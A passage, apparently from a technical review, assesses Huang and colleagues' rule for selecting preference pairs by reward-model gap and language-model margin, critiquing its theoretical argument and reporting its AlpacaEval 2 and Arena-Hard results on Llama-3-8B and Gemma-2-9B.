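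Their theoretical argument is weaker. They measure the squared difference between the loss on the recorded label and the expected loss, and conclude that this difference falls as gaps grow. They reach this conclusion by replacing the average of a product with a product of averages, although both factors depend on the same gap. For a model with the correct margin z, the difference on a pair is zσ(−z), which is zero for an exact tie, rises until z is about 1.3, and then falls.

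Huang and colleagues' rule favours pairs with a large gap under a reward model and a small margin under the language model. This avoids part of the conflict because a label's reliability depends on the true gap, while the curvature during training depends on the current margin. A pair can therefore have a reliable label and a well-curved loss until the model has learned it. The curvature still disappears as the margin approaches a large target, so the rule helps the model learn the order of the two responses more than the exact size of the gap.

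Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the 40% of pairs that scored highest under their rule, about 24,000 pairs. This raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, by 2.5 and 6.2 points compared with training on a random 40%. Win rates on Arena-Hard, a similar test, rose by 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting only by the reward model's gap or only by the language model's margin also beat random selection, but by less. A reward model had labelled all the pairs, so the experiment tests the rule on that model's systematic errors and doesn't show how well the rule would handle random flips by human annotators.
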